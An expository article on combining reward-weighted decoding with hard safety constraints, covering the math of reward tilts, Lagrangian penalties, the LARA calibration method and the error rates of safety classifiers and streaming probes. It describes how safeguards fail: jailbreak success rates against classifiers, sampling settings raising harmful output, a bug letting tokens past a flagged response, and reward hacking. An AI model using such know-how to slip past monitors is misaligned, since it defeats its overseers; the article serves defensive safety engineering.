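# Combining reward-weighted sampling with hard safety constraints at decoding time

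## Why reweighting by reward leaves harmful text possible

A large language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, decoding, picks one token and adds it to the text. Developers can change what a model writes by training it further, which alters its internal weights, or by changing only the decoding procedure. The second approach avoids repeated training runs and lets developers adjust their aims from one request to the next.

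Operators steer a language model to make better responses more frequent and to prevent some responses, such as working malware, from ever appearing. For the first goal, they can use a reward model, a program that expresses a soft preference by giving each response a numerical score. The second goal needs a hard constraint, a rule that forbids those responses. A low reward can't replace this rule because it makes harmful text rare but never impossible, and we can derive a limit on how rare it can become with a few lines of algebra.

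### A language model as a distribution over responses

Write x for a prompt and y for a complete response. The unmodified model, or base model, gives every response a probability p(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The network produces a raw score z for each token, and the softmax function turns token k's score into a probability, exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls such a distribution dense. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the base model gives every finite response some probability, including harmful ones.

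Any particular response of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability, whether or not it is harmful, so the probability of a single response is little use for measuring safety. Instead, let the safe set S be all responses that are actually safe, and let the harmful mass h be the total probability of all other responses. If h is 1% for some prompt, on average one in a hundred responses to that prompt is harmful.

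Common adjustments, such as changing the temperature or training the model further, do not reduce any token's probability to zero. Temperature divides all the raw scores by one number before the softmax, which flattens or sharpens the distribution, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every token keeps a strictly positive probability. Further training has the same limitation, which *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a constraint that forbids the single token "bad". A developer could sample a large set of texts, delete those that contain the token, and train the model on the rest. The new model would produce "bad" less often, but its softmax would still give the token a positive probability at every step.

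### The reward tilt

Suppose that a reward model gives each response a score r(x,y). The reward tilt multiplies every response's probability by the exponential of its score and rescales:

p_β(y|x) = p(y|x) × exp(β r(x,y)) / Z

Z is the sum of p(y|x) exp(β r(x,y)) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The number β sets the strength of the tilt. At β = 0 the base model is unchanged, and as β grows, probability moves towards high-scoring responses.

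This particular formula has a strong claim on anyone who wants more reward without straying far from the base model. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), the average under q of log(q/p). It is zero when q and p coincide and positive otherwise. For any distribution q with finite expected reward and finite divergence from p, substituting the definition of the tilt gives

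E_q[r] − (1/β) KL(q‖p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(q‖p_β)

The left side is the objective, expected reward minus a penalty for divergence from the base model. On the right, only the last term depends on q, and it is never positive. The objective is therefore largest when that term is zero, which happens only if q equals p_β. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result this way but uses β for the inverse quantity; *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) states it with β as above. Dymetman also traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it independently.

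Much ordinary alignment training makes the same trade-off. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), many reinforcement-learning methods maximize expected reward with a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. If such training reached its exact optimum, the model would have the tilted distribution and therefore the same limitations.

### The floor under the harmful mass

Let every reward lie between 0 and R. A harmful response then has its probability multiplied by exp(βr), which is at least 1, and the sum of these products over all harmful responses is at least h. The divisor Z is an average of exp(βr) under the base model, and so it is at most exp(βR). Dividing one by the other gives the floor:

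harmful mass after the tilt ≥ h × exp(−βR)

The tilt cannot push the probability of harmful text below this level, no matter what the reward model scores or how well. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives the same bound with R = 2B. For rewards between −B and B and a tilt of strength η, the ratio of new to old probability stays between exp(−2ηB) and exp(2ηB).

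In the best case for the tilt, the reward gives 1 to every safe response and 0 to every harmful one, and the floor is nearly exact. The tilt then multiplies the odds of harm (the harmful mass divided by the safe mass) by exactly exp(−β). If the base harmful mass is 1%, β = 5 reduces it to about 7 in 100,000 and β = 10 to about 5 in 10 million. At β = 10, a service that answers a billion such requests would still send out about 460 harmful responses.

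| β | Harmful responses per billion, base harmful mass 1% | Harmful responses per billion, base harmful mass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000,000 | 600,000,000 |
| 5 | 68,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 10 | 460 | 68,000 |
| 16 | 1 | 170 |

The right-hand column matters because the base harmful mass depends on the prompt, which the user chooses. A prompt that raises the mass from 1% to 60% multiplies the odds of harm by about 148, or e⁵, which cancels the effect of five units of β. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved, under assumptions about how a model mixes good and bad behaviour, that for any behaviour that alignment makes rarer but does not eliminate, some prompt can bring it back.

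Real reward models suppress harm less than the perfect one. Suppose that harmful responses score 0.8 instead of 0, perhaps because they are fluent and detailed. At β = 10 the odds of harm fall by a factor of only e², and about one response in 730 is still harmful. A reward that measures only helpfulness can make harm more likely. If it gives 1 to harmful answers and 0 to safe ones, β = 5 raises the harmful mass from 1% to 60%.

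With a perfect reward, a large enough β makes the probability of harmful text negligible. At β = 60, the example leaves a harmful mass of roughly 10⁻²⁸. But a reward model usually gives graded scores, so a very large β also concentrates the output on the few responses with the highest scores, including those the model scores too highly by mistake. Achieving high scores without the quality they should measure is known as reward hacking, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* calibrates the weights of an ensemble of reward models to reduce it. Raising β for safety therefore lowers the quality of the safe answers.

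Reweighting by reward with a KL penalty never reduces the probability of harmful text to zero. If a distribution gives harmful text no probability, moving a small share ε of probability back to it lowers the expected reward by at most an amount proportional to ε. The divergence from the base model falls by roughly ε × log(h/ε), where h is the base model's probability of harmful text, and log(h/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks. For a small enough ε, the gain from lower divergence therefore exceeds the loss of reward, whatever finite reward the operator has chosen.

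### Truncation to the safe set

A hard constraint gives forbidden responses probability zero. The simplest way to define the resulting distribution is to delete everything outside the safe set and rescale what is left:

p_S(y|x) = p(y|x) / p(S|x) if y is in S, and 0 otherwise

where p(S|x) is the total probability of the safe responses, or 1 − h. In the running example every safe response becomes about 1% more probable, and the proportions among safe responses stay as they were. Many other distributions obey the constraint too, including one that always returns the same polite refusal. Kim and colleagues single out the truncated one because, of all distributions that satisfy the constraint, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. That divergence equals −log p(S|x), which is about 0.01 when harmful text makes up 1% of the output. Removing the last harmful response is cheap by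 this measure, so long as the safe responses are common to begin with.

The reward tilt and truncation meet at infinity. Charge each harmful response a penalty M, multiply its probability by exp(−M), and leave safe responses alone. After rescaling, the harmful mass is

h exp(−M) / (1 − h + h exp(−M))

The probability of harmful text is positive for every finite penalty M. As M grows without limit, that probability tends to zero, and the probability of each safe response y tends to p(y|x) / p(S|x), where S is the set of safe responses. This limit is p truncated to S, so a hard constraint can be treated as an infinite penalty.

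In practice operators choose finite penalties. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) observes that existing decoding-time methods typically optimize a single score, so their users must either ignore explicit safety constraints or encode them as hand-tuned penalties. Tuning is difficult when the helpfulness reward favors harmful text. With rewards between 0 and R and a tilt of strength β, a penalty M guarantees only that the odds of harm are at most exp(βR − M) times the base odds. At β = 10 and R = 1, a penalty of 10 may leave harmful text as common as it was in the base model. Anyone who then raises β, or switches to a reward model with a wider range, has to set the penalty again. Rather than tuning by hand, the paper estimates the penalty's weight from a small calibration set. This should give a better weight, but any finite weight still leaves harmful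 text possible.

Within a single response, a decoder can also either reweight or delete candidates for the next token. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) compares an exponential tilt, which changes the probability of every token according to its estimated safety, with a threshold, which excludes tokens whose estimated safety falls below it and keeps the rest in their original proportions.

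The distribution p_S is much easier to write down than to sample from, because the correct probability for each next token depends on how all the possible continuations would end. Kim and colleagues prove that no fast method works in general, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. They construct a base model that writes out a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a constraint that is quick to check and accepts only correct solutions. A fast token-by-token model with exactly the truncated distribution could be used to determine whether a given puzzle has any solution, which nobody knows how to do quickly. A decoder that enforces a hard constraint while staying close to p_S must therefore do extra computation during generation.

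### Why top-k and top-p sampling are no substitute

Most language-model services already rule out some text at decoding time. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the general method: at each step, keep a set of allowed tokens, set the probabilities of all others to zero, and rescale those that remain. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* puts at 0.9 to 0.95. Because both methods give excluded tokens a probability of exactly zero, they make some harmful responses impossible to generate.

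Truncation methods such as top-p sampling remove improbable tokens, which are not necessarily the harmful ones. For example, a model that has begun to comply with a dangerous request might assign probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25 to two tokens that continue the instructions, 0.12 to a neutral word, 0.05 to a token that would start a refusal, and 0.03 to everything else. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the first three tokens, which add up to 0.92, and removes the refusal token. Rescaling the remaining probabilities then raises the chance of continuing the instructions from 0.80 to about 0.87.

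Truncation samplers also exclude harmless text. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) argues that they systematically exclude tokens that a human writer would choose. Which tokens they exclude can also depend on settings unrelated to safety. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains that top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, while top-p, applied after temperature scaling, keeps a set that changes with temperature. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues in which changing sampling settings such as temperature was enough to substantially raise the rate of harmful completions in aligned models.

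A decoder can combine top-p sampling with a reward tilt. The truncated model is then the base model, and the floor applies to whatever harmful probability mass remains after truncation.

### Support-preserving alignment

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call an alignment method support-preserving if every response that was possible before alignment remains possible afterwards. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback, direct preference optimization (a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses) and the exponential reward tilt in this class, provided that none of them sets any probability to zero. They contrast these methods with an "ideal eliminator", the base model truncated to its safe responses.

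Dutt and colleagues' first theorem states that harmful text keeps a positive probability whenever the base model gave it one and the method multiplies that probability by a positive factor. The reward tilt always meets the second condition, since exp(βr)/Z is positive for any finite reward. The theorem does not determine how large the remaining probability is. The bound h × exp(−βR) gives a size, but only for rewards with a known range. Dutt and colleagues also argue that filters with a limited number of queries leave some harm behind, a claim that rests on further assumptions about the filter and on experiments with a keyword-based measure of harm.

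## Deciding what the constraint must promise

A safety constraint can guarantee that harm is low on average, that it is rare, or that it never happens. To compare these guarantees, we can assign each response y to a prompt x a cost c(x,y) that increases with its harmfulness. In practice, this cost usually comes from a cost model trained on comparisons of which of two responses is more harmful.

- An average limit requires the mean cost of the responses to stay at or below a budget τ.
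- A chance constraint counts a response as a violation if its cost exceeds a threshold, and requires the probability of a violation to stay below a level δ.
- A zero-violation rule requires that probability to be zero. A model that meets it complies almost surely.

### What an average can hide

Suppose every response from one model costs 1. For a second model, 99 responses in 100 cost 0 and the other costs 100. Both models have an average cost of 1. The table adds a third model with the same average and counts any cost above 10 as a violation.

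| Costs of the responses | Violations | Average at most 1 | Violations below 0.1% | No violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cost 1 | 0 | met | met | met |
| 1 in 100 costs 100, the rest 0 | 1% | met | broken | broken |
| 1 in 10,000 costs 10,000, the rest 0 | 0.01% | met | met | broken |

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves the general version of the second row. For any threshold and violation rate whose product is below the average limit, some distribution of costs meets the limit while exceeding the threshold at that rate. The third row shows a weakness of chance constraints, which limit how often violations happen but not how bad they are.

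If costs are never negative, a limit of τ on the average cost implies a chance constraint, though a loose one. By Markov's inequality, at most a share τ/t of responses can have a cost above t. Entesari and Fazlyab in effect rely on this in their work on fine-tuning. They allow the model's loss on a known safe answer to rise by more than 0.1 for at most 5% of their safety examples. Gradient-based training can't optimize a count directly, so they replace the count with a ramp. At their settings, the ramp equals ten times any increase in loss, so the rule becomes an average limit of 0.005 on those increases. This limit is stricter than the 5% rule and implies it.

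Markov's inequality fails when costs can be negative, as they can in much of this literature. In the framework described by *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the strict goal is to keep the cost of every response below zero. That problem is hard to solve with neural networks, so many researchers limit the average cost instead. Very harmless responses can then offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses at −6 and one at +14 average −4. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also enforces safety only on average, arguing that training against the worst possible response is brittle. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes a compromise, comparing the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model so that rare, severe failures also count.

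An operator also has to decide whether the promise applies to each prompt or only to the average across prompts. If 999 prompts in 1,000 never produce a harmful response and the last one always does, only 0.1% of responses are harmful overall, but a user who knows the bad prompt gets a harmful response every time. A promise that holds for each prompt separately rules this out.

Some methods give a probabilistic guarantee about the procedure that produces the model, not about each response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a model under a pessimistic version of a limit on average harm, then tests it. Its theorem bounds the probability that this procedure returns a model that breaks the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a model that meets it may still write harmful responses regularly.

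### The target that combines reward and a hard constraint

Under a zero-violation rule, the operator may choose any distribution q that gives probability zero to every response outside the safe set S. The best such q maximizes expected reward minus (1/β) KL(q‖p), the same objective that led to the reward tilt.

For a safe response, the truncated distribution p_S equals p divided by p(S|x), so log(q/p) = log(q/p_S) − log p(S|x). Averaging over q gives

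KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) − log p(S|x)

The last term is the same for every allowed q. The operator therefore faces the original problem with p_S in place of p, and the solution is the reward tilt of p_S:

p*(y|x) = p(y|x) × 1{y in S} × exp(β r(x,y)) / Z_S

Here 1{y in S} is 1 if the response is safe and 0 otherwise, and Z_S is the sum of p(y|x) exp(β r(x,y)) over the safe responses. The formula is defined only if p(S|x) is positive. If the base model never produces a safe response to some prompt, a decoder that only reweights its output has to abstain.

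By the same equation, truncation alone produces a KL divergence of −log p(S|x) from the base model. With no reward, the best choice is q = p_S, which makes KL(q‖p_S) zero and leaves only the last term. That term is 0.69 when half of the base model's output is safe, and 6.9 when one response in a thousand is. Einbinder and colleagues prove the equivalent result for a single token: of all next-token distributions that exclude tokens below a safety threshold, the truncated and rescaled base distribution is the unique closest one to the base model.

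In practice, nobody can check S directly. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines the hard filter as the base model truncated to the responses that a learned safety test accepts. The decoder guarantees that every response it returns has passed the test, but it can still return harmful text that the test accepts.

Developers can also train a model towards the combined target. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues derive a closed-form optimum for the safety-constrained training problem and approximate it by editing the training data. They swap the two responses in any comparison where a harmful response was preferred to a safe one. They report safety near 100%, but with more conservative answers. Like any softmax model, the trained model can approach the target but never reach it.

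### Four responses, worked through

Suppose the base model has only four possible responses to a prompt. A and B are safe, and C and D are harmful. C has the highest reward, perhaps because it answers a dangerous question in full. The table shows the probability of each response, with β = 1 wherever a tilt applies. The penalty applies only to C and D.

| | A | B | C (harmful) | D (harmful) | Total harmful |
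|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | |
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Truncated to S, no tilt | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilt alone | 28.8% | 39.1% | 31.9% | 0.2% | 32.1% |
| Tilt with a penalty of 5 | 42.3% | 57.4% | 0.3% | 0.002% | 0.3% |
| Tilt and hard constraint | 42.4% | 57.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each probability in the "tilt alone" row is the base probability multiplied by exp(reward), then divided by the sum of the four products. The products are 1.631, 2.217, 1.808 and 0.010, and they sum to 5.665. The tilt more than triples the harmful mass, and almost all of the increase comes from C.

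The odds of harm after the tilt are 1.818 to 3.848, or 0.47. A penalty of 5 divides these odds by about 148. Reducing the probability of harm to one in a million takes a penalty of about 13.07. For this prompt, the output is then practically the same as under the hard constraint. But if the tilted model were 99.9% likely to write something harmful on another prompt, the same penalty would leave about one harmful response in 470. The hard constraint would still leave none, although only one draw in a thousand from that tilted model would be safe.

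The constraint also lowers average reward. Truncating the base model removes the high-scoring C and reduces the average from 1.47 to 1.33. Adding the tilt raises it to 1.58, compared with 2.03 for the tilt alone. The combined target has a divergence from the base model of 0.229. Of this, 0.105 (−log 0.9) comes from truncation and the rest from the tilt.

### Filtering and tilting in either order

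The combined target multiplies each base probability by two factors, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Filtering first gives A and B probabilities of 66.7% and 33.3%, which the tilt then changes to 42.4% and 57.6%. Tilting first gives them 28.8% and 39.1%, and deleting C and D and rescaling then produces the same final probabilities. The amount of work differs, because the filter discards 10% of draws from the base model and 32% of draws from the tilted one.

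This works because each response's factor depends on that response alone. Practical decoders often break this condition. Best-of-N, for example, draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, so whether it returns B depends on the other draws. With N = 2, if the decoder picks the higher-scoring draw and then tests it, it picks C 17% of the time and has nothing to return. It returns B in 55% of the remaining cases. If it tests both draws first and then picks the higher-scoring one that passes, it has nothing to return only 1% of the time and returns B in 52% of the remaining cases. Neither order matches the exact target's 57.6%.

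The order also matters when a decoder blocks text token by token. Suppose B and C begin with the same words, and A and D begin differently. The result is safe with probability 0.30/0.39, or 77%, if the base model finishes the shared opening, but only 55% if the tilted model does. A rule that requires at least 70% would accept the opening using the base model's probability and block it using the tilted model's. Blocking it would also remove B, the best safe answer.

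### Lagrangian penalties are soft tilts

The standard way to optimize reward under an average limit is to put a price on cost. This price, the Lagrange multiplier λ, is a number of zero or more, and the operator maximizes r − λc instead of r. The solution is then

p_λ(y|x) = p(y|x) × exp(β (r(x,y) − λ c(x,y))) / Z

Subtracting a penalty λc from the reward r gives a reward tilt with r − λc as the reward, so the lower bound on the probability of harmful outputs still applies when λ is finite and the scores are bounded.

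In the four-response example, let C and D cost 1 and let A and B cost 0. The average cost is then the probability of harm, so limiting the average cost is the same as imposing a chance constraint. At β = 1, λ must be 2.2 for a limit of 5%, 3.8 for 1% and 6.2 for 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in the limit adds about 2.3 to λ. The usual theory doesn't cover a limit of zero, because it assumes Slater's condition, which requires some distribution to have an average cost strictly below the limit. With costs of 0 and 1, no distribution can average less than zero.

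Training methods used this combined score before decoding methods did. According to *BSO* (2026), CDPO (2024) relabelled preference data with r − λc, and CAN (2024) solved for the best multiplier before training began. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead fixes the penalty in advance and applies it only while the average cost exceeds its limit. It proves that the excess stays below ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε, so making the guarantee ten times tighter requires multiplying λ by ten. In practice, the paper uses a moderate fixed λ. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* that a tunable multiplier makes it hard to maximize reward and satisfy an almost-sure constraint together, and they track a safety budget during generation instead.

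### Calibrating the penalty: LARA

Yaswanth Chittepu, Ativ Joshi, Sohini Chintala and Scott Niekum brought the Lagrangian approach to decoding in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. The operator sets a limit τ on the average cost, and their method, LARA, finds the corresponding λ. Raising λ never raises the average cost of the tilted distribution, so LARA can use binary search, trying a larger λ when the cost is above τ and a smaller one when it is below.

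They took 2,000 calibration prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses with harm labels. The base model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and a reward model and a cost model scored them. For each candidate λ, the search weights a prompt's 20 responses in proportion to exp(β(r − λc)) and computes their weighted average cost. Trying another λ only changes the weights, so the model doesn't have to write new responses. To leave a margin for unfamiliar prompts, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration set, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. They call this margin a heuristic and do not analyse it theoretically.

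LARA guarantees an average cost of at most τ over prompts like those in the calibration set. The guarantee holds for the tilted distribution over whole responses. Chittepu and colleagues apply it to best-of-N, which only approximates that distribution, and they describe using the same λ in token-by-token decoders as a heuristic.

The LARA paper also proves a bound on the error in the estimated λ, but the bound's constants grow exponentially with the range of the scores. For example, with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1, a search over λ from 0 to 1, and 20 responses per prompt, one term of the bound on the error in the average cost is about 345, although that error can never exceed 2. The evidence for LARA at this sample size is therefore experimental.

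The main experiments used two small models from 2024, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. For Llama, the team varied the budget and measured the average cost of responses chosen by best-of-20:

| Budget τ | Calibrated λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | |

The average cost met the budget whenever the search found a λ. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 required a λ ten times as large, and no λ was large enough for −5.00, because reweighting can only select from responses the base model already generates.

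The team then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, scoring the responses with separate reward and cost models. Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding-time methods. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and competitive on harmlessness, but Safe RLHF, which retrains the model under an average limit, did better overall.

By contrast, GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model also used as a judge, gave best-of-20 nearly the same ratings whether λ was zero, calibrated or too large. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for the benefit of calibration comes from learned scores much like those that LARA optimizes. The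 comparisons also report average scores, so they don't show how often any method produced a harmful response.

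## Choosing the test that decides what counts as safe

Nobody can check the safe set S directly, so a decoder relies on a safety test, such as a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a second language model. The responses that pass the test form the accepted set. A proof that a decoder never violates its constraint rules out harmful responses only to the extent that the accepted set matches S. The reward tilt makes any mismatch matter more, because it favours the highest-scoring accepted responses whether or not they are harmful.

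### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept is harmful text that the test passes, and a false reject is safe text that it blocks. Papers on classifiers usually call these false negatives and false positives, because a positive result means the classifier detected harm.

Suppose the test passes a share a of harmful responses and blocks a share b of safe ones. If the base model's harmful mass is h, the acceptance rate q and the contamination κ (the share of accepted responses that are in fact harmful) are

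q = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − b)

κ = h × a / q

Contamination depends on h, and therefore on the prompt. A decoder that redraws until a sample passes the test returns harmful text at a rate equal to the contamination.

Most tests compute a score and block any response that scores above a threshold. The table uses an invented example in which scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for safe responses and 3 for harmful ones.

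| Threshold | Safe responses blocked | Harmful responses passed | κ, base harmful mass 1% | κ, base harmful mass 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 3.9% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 8.8% | 0.09% | 12% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 0.25% | 27% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% | 0.54% | 45% |

Raising the threshold blocks less safe text but lets more harmful text through, and only a better test reduces both errors at once. The AUROC, a common summary of a test's quality, does not show this tradeoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Here it is 98.3%, yet a threshold that blocks only one safe response in a thousand would let through more than half of the harmful ones.

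In practice, developers often set a limit on false rejects first. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes tests that Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. Anthropic's researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attack attempts within set limits on false rejects, accepting whatever rate of false accepts resulted. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-reject rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real user chats.

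### What each kind of test reads and when it can act

| Test | What it reads | When it can act | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or formal checker | The characters or structure of the text | At any token, or at the end | Misses harm that the rule doesn't describe |
| Whole-exchange classifier | Prompt and response together | At the end, or after each batch of tokens | Misjudges text unlike its training examples |
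| Streaming classifier | The text so far, or the model's internal activations | At every token | Flags too late, or stops a response that would have ended safely |
| Cost model with a running score | Prompt and text so far | Whenever the total crosses a limit | Harmless passages can offset harmful ones |
| Judge model | Prompt, response and a written policy | Usually at the end | Confuses harm with other qualities |

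**Fixed rules** include keyword lists and regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of characters. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, describes such rules as transparent and fast but brittle against new attacks. They are exact when the constraint can be written as a rule. If the output must be valid JSON, a standard data format, the rule defines safety and the accepted set is identical to S. Nobody can write such a rule for "no working malware". A keyword list would block a lecture on ransomware and pass any malware that contained none of the listed words.

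A formal checker, such as a program that verifies a proof about a piece of code, can rule out false accepts for any property stated precisely. But it also produces false rejects. No algorithm can settle every question about what an arbitrary program will do, so the checker has to reject any code it can't verify, including some that is harmless.

**Whole-exchange classifiers** learn from labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules that names permitted and restricted content. They had a language model write examples of both kinds and trained the classifiers on them. More training data and larger underlying models made the classifiers more robust. The first version used separate classifiers for prompts and responses. But a response such as "yes, the second one" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question, so *Constitutional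 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both. Classifiers from different developers use different boundaries between safe and unsafe, and two widely used ones, Llama Guard and HarmBench's, can disagree about the same response.

**Streaming classifiers** score unfinished text. At every token, the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained estimates whether the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops generating when the score crosses the threshold. This score resembles 1 − V, where V is the probability that the base model would finish the response safely. The two differ because the classifier learned from responses written by a model without safety training, and the guarded model may finish the same opening differently.

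Cunningham and colleagues instead built a streaming test that detects harm that has already appeared. Their probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the internal numbers the guarded model computes anyway as it writes. Its training data have one label per exchange, so if two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the opening's score towards 0.5. The team's training loss gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless. The team also averages scores over 16 tokens so that a single spike doesn't trigger a block. A low score doesn't mean that the response will end safely, so a decoder that needs V can't simply use such a probe in its place.

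A streaming test with a low false-reject rate also tends to act later. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) measures three streaming tests on 813 unsafe responses:

| Streaming test | Unsafe responses caught, 5% false alarms | Median delay, 5% false alarms | Median delay, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA, the paper's own method | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
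| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |

Some of the difference in delay may come from the decision rules, since Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two unsafe tokens in a row before it flags anything. Even at the looser setting, each test missed at least 15% of the unsafe responses. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives an average AUROC of at least 0.974 for every model it covers, although on different data. As in the invented example, a test can have a high AUROC and still accept many unsafe responses.

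A service that shows text as the model writes it can't take back what the user has read, so any delay in the test matters unless the service holds back the newest tokens until the test clears them. Errors in the surrounding software can also add delay, as in the bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, where an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response.

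**Cost models** rate harm on a scale, often with zero as the limit of what counts as safe. They learn from comparisons, which give only the order of the costs, so they need separate harm labels to place the zero correctly. A running score adds up the costs of successive passages. If three passages have costs of 2, 3 and −6, the final total is −1 and the response passes, although the total was 5 after the second passage. A test that checks the total after every passage would have stopped it.

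**Judge models** are general-purpose language models that receive a policy and a response and return a verdict. They can consider context and intent, but they take more compute to run. When Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, it refused more ordinary traffic and used more compute than the trained classifiers with all three versions of the prompt. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning-based judge is slow enough that smaller classifiers select what it assesses, and it sometimes runs separately from the conversation to keep replies fast. Judges can also misread content. The model that graded the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers had difficulty separating harmless knowledge from actionable instructions, and in the LARA experiments GPT-4o-mini largely treated helpfulness and harmlessness as the same thing.

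A model can also judge its own conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, append a short instruction after each reply that asks Claude to assess the exchange. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger judge flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another test, so they don't include harm that both tests miss. At present, self-assessment only monitors conversations and does not block anything itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

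### Deployed classifiers and their costs

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. A revised version, which guarded only against chemical-weapons content, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased compute by 23.7%. With rules that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

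In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, using testers whom Anthropic paid to break each one. They counted a serious breach when a single attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute, first generation = 100 | Ordinary queries refused | Serious breaches per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
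| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Part of the compute reduction comes from newer models and a more efficient pipeline, which alone cut the second-stage classifier's compute to about a third of the exchange classifier's. The rest comes from the cascade, in which a small first stage screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger second stage. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses c, and a share e of exchanges goes on to the second, the average is c + e. In the two-stage system, c was about one third and e about 10%, so the average was 0.43 and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. The production system uses a probe as its first stage. On a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly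 8 billion for a small separate classifier, so c is practically zero. With 5.5% of traffic going on to the second stage, the average falls to 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction from the two-stage system that the team reports. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

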